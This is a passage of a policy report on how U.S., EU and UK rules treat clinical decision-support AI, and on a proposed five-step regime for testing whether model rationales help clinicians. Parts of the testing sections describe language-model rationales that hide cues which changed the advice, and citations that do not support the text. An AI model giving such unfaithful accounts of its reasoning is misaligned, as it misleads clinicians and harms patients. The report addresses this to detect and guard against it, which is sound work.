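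The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But it asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. A framework limited in that way would not settle whether a language model's rationale can take a tool outside that definition.

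### The rise and fall of model documentation

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried requiring documentation about the tool instead of reasons for each recommendation. ONC certifies electronic records software. Certified software supports the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

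A rule known as HTI-1 set new requirements for decision support in this software, starting on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). If the software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, its developer had to give users a set of 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's repeal, lists attributes such as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

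The information had to be in plain language. It could be on the main screen, or users could reach it by clicking through to more detail or following a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital might learn from a model card that a sepsis score had never been tried on children, but the card could not show a nurse why the score had flagged a particular patient.

The requirement will have lasted less than two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC then scaled back its plans, and the final rule removes only 14 criteria, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). But it still abolishes the source attributes and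 the risk-management duty. The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), has a publication date of October 28, 2026, and takes effect 60 days later, which Nonalgorithmic gives as December 28.

#### The reasons and the objections

When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic summarizes the reasons for the final decision: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole, not just the end of model cards, to save $1.55 billion.

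A large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers of a model card are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not the clinicians who use it. Nonalgorithmic agrees and expects hospitals will now get this information only if they demand it in their contracts.

If clinicians rarely open the cards, the cards probably do little for decisions at the bedside, but a purchasing committee may need to read them only once. Evidence of how often committees used the cards, and whether they turned down weak tools as a result, would further strengthen the case for keeping them.

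Another serious limitation of model cards was that developers wrote them. Independent researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, which the vendor's documentation had not shown. But a required card can at least give a hospital a specific claim to check against data from its own patients.

ONC's argument that safety is the FDA's job is less convincing, because the FDA does not review exempt software. In its guidance, the FDA does ask developers of exempt tools to describe their data and validation studies. This information overlaps considerably with the source attributes, so Nonalgorithmic is slightly too pessimistic in predicting that it will exist only where a hospital's contract requires it. But the FDA's request is not binding, and developers can sell an exempt tool without first sending the FDA anything.

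The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required developers to disclose, among other things, whether a tool used specific demographic data. Hospitals will still have to comply with the nondiscrimination rule, but they will lose a guaranteed source of the information they need to do so.

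### The European Union

European law offers no similar incentive to show a basis, because adding a rationale does not move a tool to a lower risk class. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. Class IIa is the second-lowest of four risk classes, and an independent body must assess devices in it before sale. The software moves to class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must also support their devices with clinical evidence.

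The EU's AI Act (2024) adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore receive detailed information about a tool that gives no reason for any individual result.

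Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. Awareness may not be enough, though, since planted errors misled even physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

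#### What patients can ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Ankolekar describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven recommendations, but notes that it doesn't define what counts as a meaningful explanation in clinical practice.

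The right is also limited to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than because it is listed there, so a patient whose radiologist used an AI tool to read a scan would usually have no claim under Article 86.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not fill this gap. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, but most medical AI only advises a clinician who makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. If a doctor simply accepts whatever the software recommends, the patient may get neither a real review nor an explanation.

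Ankolekar would judge explanations by whether patients can use them. A patient should learn what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are. Telling patients this requires little detail about how the model works, so a tool could meet a patient's needs without giving the doctor a way to check its reasoning.

#### When the rules apply

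The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The original text applied the high-risk requirements to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, at the latest. Hospitals and developers therefore need to work from the amended Act rather than the 2024 dates.

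In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. This could matter more than the delay, because Articles 13 and 14 would then affect these devices only as far as the EU wrote similar requirements into its device rules.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also treats much decision-support software as a medical device. Its guidance distinguishes software that only provides information from software that performs a calculation or interprets data for the clinician. The second type is more likely to be a device if clinicians rely on the result without reviewing the underlying data. This resembles the American idea of independent review but puts more emphasis on what clinicians do in practice.

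The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's health department jointly published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend that developers tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A developer whose model has no readable logic can follow this advice without providing a rationale.

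In 2021, the same three regulators had advised developers to focus on how well people and AI perform together, not only on how well the model performs alone. Following that advice requires studying people who use the tool, so it comes closer to addressing whether a rationale helps. But the advice is not binding, and it doesn't call for comparing the tool with and without its rationale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care.

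## What evidence hospitals and regulators should ask for

American, European and British rules do not require a developer to prove that a rationale improves clinicians' decisions, so a hospital that wants proof has to demand it from the developer or gather it itself. Five steps would supply most of that proof, starting with inexpensive tests that involve no patients. Each step tests the rationale as well as the advice, because even an accurate tool makes mistakes, and its rationale can make them persuasive.

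| Step | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory tests on local cases | Whether cited details affect the advice, whether the rationale discloses planted cues, and whether citations support the text | Cited details matter no more than uncited ones, cues often change the advice without appearing in the rationale, or a citation does not support a recommended treatment |
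| 2. User study with seeded errors | Adherence to correct and to wrong advice, with and without the rationale | The study cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in adherence to wrong advice |
| 3. Silent running on live data | Accuracy, number of alerts, and false statements about patients | Staff could not handle the alerts, or rationales often misstate the record |
| 4. Staged rollout with randomized display | Treatment decisions, delays and harm, with and without the rationale | The rationale leads to more wrong or delayed treatment |
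| 5. Monitoring, repeated after updates | Overrides, reading time and later outcomes | Adherence to wrong advice climbs, or a new version fails the earlier tests |

The hospital should set its stopping rules before it sees any data. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, also recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. The numerical limits suggested below are judgments, and riskier tools should have stricter ones.

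If the rationale fails testing but the advice does not, the hospital may be able to use the advice alone. In the United States, however, a tool that doesn't show the basis for its advice can lose its exemption from the medical device rules. The developer of an exempt tool could keep displaying the minimum explanation the FDA expects and compare that version with one that shows the full rationale.

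### Laboratory tests on local cases

The tests should use a few hundred of the hospital's own records, with identifying details removed, rather than exam questions. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. They also found that existing benchmarks cover faithfulness less well than any other part of clinical reasoning, so a hospital can't simply buy a finished test.

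The testers apply the deletion test described earlier to both cited and uncited details, and rerun unchanged cases to see how often the advice changes by chance. If removing cited details changes the advice no more often than removing uncited ones, the hospital should not present the text as the reason for the advice.

The testers look for hidden cues by adding a wrong suspected diagnosis to the referral note, or by changing the patient's race or insurance. They record whether the advice changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. A hospital might reject a tool if, in more than one case in 20, the wrong diagnosis changes the advice and the rationale doesn't mention it. All three commercial models in the earlier hint experiment would have failed by a wide margin, although those hints were unusually blunt.

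The number of cases limits what a clean result can prove. If testers find no undisclosed cue in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. If they find none in 50 cases, it could be about 6%.

For citations, hospitals can start from the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The framework covers language models that retrieve medical documents and show clinicians the references. It suggests at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, 100% verifiable citations, and hallucinations (invented or false content) in under 5% of outputs with references. This standard is demanding, given that in the earlier citation test about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the cited source. To catch such statements, testers need to read the cited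 passages as well as confirm that the sources exist.

Average scores can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. They recommend scoring systems in which high scores on other criteria cannot offset a critical failure. By that standard, one unsupported drug dose should delay a tool's approval even if its other citations are excellent.

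Bolla and colleagues describe their faithfulness measures as suitable for screening, not certification. A decision-support tool that passes should then be tested with clinicians, who may respond badly even to a faithful rationale.

### A user study with seeded errors

The developer randomly assigns clinicians to see either the tool's advice alone or the same advice with its rationale. Both groups judge the same cases, including some where the advice is wrong. The wrong advice and its rationale should come from the tool itself, because errors that researchers invent tend to be easier to spot.

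Suppose clinicians follow 30% of wrong advice when it comes without a rationale. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 353

These are decisions on wrong advice only. If each clinician sees four seeded errors, 353 decisions would seem to require 89 clinicians per group. But someone who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely to accept another, so four decisions from one person carry less information than four from different people. With a correlation of 0.1 between a clinician's decisions, the sample has to grow by a factor known as the design effect:

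design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

clinicians per group = 353 × 1.3 / 4 = 115

The study therefore needs about 230 clinicians. Errors in four of the 20 cases would match a tool that is right 80% of the time. At two minutes per case, the clinicians would spend about 153 hours in total.

The table compares this design with earlier experiments, using rough calculations from their published numbers. The last column gives the smallest rise from 30% that each would have had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the same correlation.

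| Experiment | Decisions on wrong advice per display | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed study | 460 | 10 points |
| Jabbour's team, heat maps | About 685, counting every case with the biased model | 8 points |
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | About 220 | 12 points |
| Johns Hopkins team, chest X-rays | About 220 | 13 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, language-model reasoning | About 90 to 150 | About 20 points |
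| Xu and colleagues, physicians and skin disease | About 95 | About 21 points |

Only the heat-map experiment was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%, which would be a serious problem in a hospital. The two experiments with language-model rationales could easily have missed it. Even the proposed study would often miss smaller effects, and it would need about 450 clinicians per group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%.

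A crossover design, in which every clinician uses both displays, would cut the total from 230 to about 160 because it compares each person with themselves. But clinicians may apply what they learned from the rationales to the cases shown without them.

The developer should have to show that the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise larger than a limit set in advance. A nonsignificant difference should not be enough to pass. A study with 20 clinicians would rarely find a significant rise, so accepting that result would reward developers for running small studies.

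The right limit depends on how much the rationale helps when the advice is correct. In the earlier worked example, where the tool was right 80% of the time, a 5-point rise in adherence to correct advice would make up for a rise of up to 12 points in adherence to wrong advice, if all errors did equal harm. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm, the limit would be 4 points. The proposed study could usually rule out a 10-point rise if the rationale had no effect on adherence to wrong advice. Ruling out a 4-point rise would take about 670 clinicians per group, which is realistic only for a large developer or several hospitals working together.

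### Silent running on live data

The hospital then runs the tool on live records without showing its output to the staff treating the patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* lists questions that hospitals can answer only at this stage, including how many alerts the tool produces in real operations and how often they are false when clinicians document care in their usual way. It also mentions differences between patient groups that did not appear in the historical data.

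Running a sepsis tool silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also prevents the alerts from prompting the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Live alerts could do this in the evaluations of Epic's models. If about 20% of alerts are correct, the hospital would need alerts for about 250 different patients to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points.

The rationale needs its own check at this stage. Historical records are complete, but in live use a laboratory result may not have arrived when the tool writes its rationale. A language model might write that lactate is normal when no one has measured it, or repeat a symptom that a doctor copied from last week's note. Reviewers should compare perhaps 200 randomly chosen rationales with the record as it stood when the tool wrote them. If more than four contain a false statement that could change treatment,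 the developer should fix the problem before any clinician sees the text.

The hospital should also decide beforehand what reviewers will do if they notice that staff have missed a patient in danger. They would have to warn the staff, even though that slightly contaminates the test.

### A rollout that randomizes the display

The hospital should first use the tool live in a few wards or clinics. Once it works safely there, the hospital can expand its use and randomize whether clinicians see the rationale. Both groups receive the same advice at the same threshold, so a difference in care between them would be due to the rationale or to chance.

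Randomizing each alert separately is simple, but clinicians may apply what they learn from one rationale to the next alert. Assigning each clinician to one version for several months avoids this and shows whether they get better at recognizing the tool's errors. Where teams discuss alerts together, the hospital may have to randomize whole wards, which requires more patients and time.

A study can collect errors quickly if the tool is often wrong. Suppose a sepsis tool sends 100 alerts a week, 80 of them false, split evenly between two versions of the display. Each version would show 353 false alerts in about nine weeks, but would take about 35 weeks to show 353 correct ones. Both periods would be longer if the same clinicians made repeated decisions.

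Deaths are too rare to serve as the main measure. Detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 15% to 14% would take about 19,500 patients in each group. A more practical measure is whether clinicians promptly treated patients who had sepsis and avoided treating those who didn't, as judged by reviewers who don't know which display the clinicians saw. An independent committee should examine deaths and serious delays throughout, with the power to stop the trial. The warfarin alert described earlier changed doctors' orders very effectively, but researchers stopped that trial because the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed.

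The main analysis should include every clinician assigned to receive the rationale, whether or not they read it. If hardly any of them read it, the display is not useful in practice, even if the text helped in the user study.

### Monitoring after launch and after each update

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the advice was right. If overrides fall from 60% to 40%, the tool may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped checking it. The hospital needs to review a random sample of alerts against the patients' later diagnoses and calculate separately how often clinicians followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Suppose clinicians normally follow 30% of wrong alerts and reviewers examine 100 wrong alerts each quarter. The quarterly figure would usually vary between 21% and 39% by chance alone, so a quarter at 45% should prompt an investigation.

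Hospitals can use audit logs to estimate how long clinicians spend reading each rationale. If clinicians close a 150-word rationale after two seconds, the hospital should shorten it or take it off the screen. After the rollout, the hospital could also keep withholding the rationale from a random tenth of clinicians to see whether the effect lasts.

CHAI suggests tracking overrides that clinicians attribute to safety concerns and how long tasks take with the tool. Both measures are useful, but neither detects when a clinician accepts bad advice without noticing that it is bad.

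An update can improve the advice but make the rationale worse. A new model may be more accurate while its rationales leave out more of the cues it uses, and a change to the prompt or the document library could have the same effect. The hospital should require its vendor to announce every such change and keep the old version available until the new one passes. Every update should go through the laboratory tests and a short silent run. A new user study is necessary only when the form or tone of the rationale changes noticeably, or when the advice starts to fail on different kinds of patients than before.

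### What current frameworks cover

Existing frameworks cover much of how to test a tool's advice. The largest gap is in comparing the same advice with and without a rationale.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small live studies, developed with the help of 151 experts. It has 27 main items and emphasizes safety, usefulness at small scale and human factors (how people and the tool work together). According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the developers of DECIDE-AI considered interpretability but left it out because a tool may be valuable whether or not clinicians can interpret its output, and they left out trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. Those are sensible reasons not to demand that every tool show its reasoning.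 But when a tool does display a rationale, clinicians respond to that text too, so a study should report its effect.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that CONSORT-AI, which applies to later randomized trials, covers how clinicians interact with the tool, the skills they need and an analysis of errors. The review also recommends documenting from the start how clinicians review, override or act on advice, even before researchers have established the model's accuracy. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to report the model's version, its prompts, the quality of its text, the level of human oversight and any results after an update. Its checklist has no item on whether a stated reason is faithful or whether users follow wrong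 advice. CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD-LLM are reporting guidelines, so a study can follow them fully and still find that a tool is harmful.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing a device in realistic simulated use, with at least 15 people from each group of users. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. A test of that size is useful for finding a confusing button, but it is far too small to measure a 10-point change in adherence. The guidance applies only to devices, so it does not cover exempt decision-support tools.

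In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, worked with CHAI on broader guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends testing tools on local data, monitoring them according to risk, reporting safety problems confidentially and checking performance after significant changes. It covers how hospitals manage AI and is explicitly not intended to validate the tools themselves.

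CHAI (2026) followed up in May with playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment and dealing with vendors. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. It covers governance, monitoring and training, among other areas, but not individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive that certified hospitals have to keep a registry of their AI tools and track changes to them. That would help a hospital know when to repeat its tests, but a certified hospital could still use a tool whose rationales no one has tested.

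| Step | What frameworks already cover | What is inference from the evidence on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Citation accuracy, misleading inputs and performance across patient groups (CHAI); reporting of model version and output quality (TRIPOD-LLM) | Testing whether stated reasons affected the advice and whether rationales disclose planted cues |
| User study | Simulated use of devices (FDA human-factors guidance) | Seeded errors, separate adherence figures, and a comparison with advice alone |
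| Silent running | Silent evaluation before a pilot (CHAI's 2026 guidance for community clinics) | Checking rationales against the record as it stood at the time |
| Staged rollout | Small pilots (CHAI); reporting of live studies and trials (DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI) | Randomizing display of the rationale |
| Monitoring | Performance, safety reports and checks after changes (Joint Commission and CHAI) | Reading time, adherence to wrong advice, and new faithfulness tests after updates |

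The table's guidance for community clinics is CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck that puts a "prospective, silent evaluation" before a small pilot.

Regulators could close part of the gap without requiring all five steps for every tool. The FDA could ask developers who rely on clinicians' independent review to submit or publish a user study with seeded errors. For the tools it clears, it could require labeling to state how often clinicians followed wrong advice with and without the rationale. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in the field, including how to detect changes over time (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The same monitoring should cover changes in how clinicians use the advice.

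### When to show the rationale

A hospital can show the rationale every time, only on request, after the clinician has recorded a view, or only when the clinician and the tool disagree. None of the experiments described earlier compared all four options, so the defaults in this table are starting points for a randomized rollout.

| Tool | Suggested default | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction or guideline alert | Always, in one or two lines | The clinician can check the rule against the chart in seconds |
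| Sepsis or other risk score | Always show missing data and the top two or three factors, with the rest on request | The alert may arrive before the clinician has formed a view |
| Image classifier | After the radiologist's first reading | The radiologist examines the whole image before seeing any marks |
| Language model that suggests a diagnosis | After the clinician records a provisional diagnosis | A fluent argument could otherwise shape the clinician's first impression |
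| Language model that checks a finished plan | Only on disagreement | The clinician has already decided, and most plans need no interruption |

Showing the rationale every time makes sense when it is short and the clinician can verify it. If it is long, clinicians may soon learn to skip it. Showing it only on request spares them the extra reading, but does little to help a clinician who is wrongly confident in the advice and so never opens the rationale.

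Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the tool's output fits radiology, where reading the scan is already a separate task. It is poorly suited to emergencies, because a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert may not have examined the patient. The evidence on whether clinicians should answer first is also mixed, and a clinician who has written down a wrong diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it. When a language model is suggesting the diagnosis, the clinician's first answer could be a quick note that they can change without explanation.

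Showing the rationale only on disagreement saves the most reading, but clinicians won't see it when they and the tool make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the tool is right in 80% of cases, and clinicians are right in 70% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. With two possible answers, they would disagree in 34% of cases, and the tool would be right in 71% of those. Clinicians should know the 71% figure, because the tool's overall accuracy of 80% overstates its reliability when they disagree with it.

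In the other 66% of cases, the clinician and the tool agree and no rationale appears. Both are wrong in about 15% of these. This is especially worrying when a language model has copied its suggestion from a referral note that the clinician has also read, because their agreement then adds little evidence that the suggestion is right. If testing shows that a tool relies on such notes, the screen should show this even when the clinician agrees with the tool.

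### Small hospitals, delays and who should pay

Few hospitals could complete all five steps alone. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues. In a survey they cite, 61% of hospitals that use AI had checked their models' accuracy on local data, and only 44% had checked for bias. A hospital with 60 beds may not have 230 clinicians to recruit for a user study. If its sepsis tool flags five patients a week, the hospital would need nearly a year to collect 250 flagged patients for silent running.

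Strict standards could also expose small hospitals to lawsuits. Palmieri and colleagues point out that courts can use respected guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care, though they may take a hospital's resources into account. A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive that at some hospitals the chief operating officer also repairs the boiler. The commission kept its certification flexible so that hospitals with few resources could manage it.

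Most of this testing is better done once than repeated at every hospital. Palmieri and colleagues compare AI tools with doctors, whose basic competence hospitals don't test from scratch because state agencies license them. The developer could arrange the main laboratory tests and the user study for each version and publish the results. Larger hospitals could run the randomized rollout. A small hospital would then test the tool on perhaps 50 of its own cases, pool its silent-running data with that of similar hospitals and monitor the tool after launch. These checks would catch only large local problems, but the hospital could compare its results with evidence from elsewhere.

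Delay is a serious objection to testing when the advice saves lives. If a sepsis tool really reduced deaths by 1.9 percentage points, as the San Diego hospitals reported, then nine or ten more patients would die if a hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year waited a year to use it. A hospital with good evidence for the advice should not withhold it while studying an optional rationale. It can introduce the advice with the simplest lawful display and add the rationale for a random half of clinicians. The laboratory tests take little time, and the hospital has to run the tool without showing clinicians its output anyway to check the advice.

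Developers should pay for the laboratory tests and the user study, because they sell the tool and can spread the cost across customers. At an assumed $150 an hour, clinicians' time for the user study would cost about $23,000. Divided among the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model in August 2025, that is about $31 each. Preparing cases and analyzing results would add several times as much, but the total would be far less than the cost of repeating the study at every hospital.

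Developers should not run the tests themselves, because systems evaluated by their own developers had about four times the odds of success in the earlier review of trials. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet AI tools. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that CHAI, with so many industry members, could entrench the dominant vendors. Publishing test protocols and results would reduce that risk, as would letting someone other than the developer choose the laboratory. Governments have good reason to fund the randomized rollouts, because a finding about when rationales help would be useful even to hospitals that never buy the tested tool.
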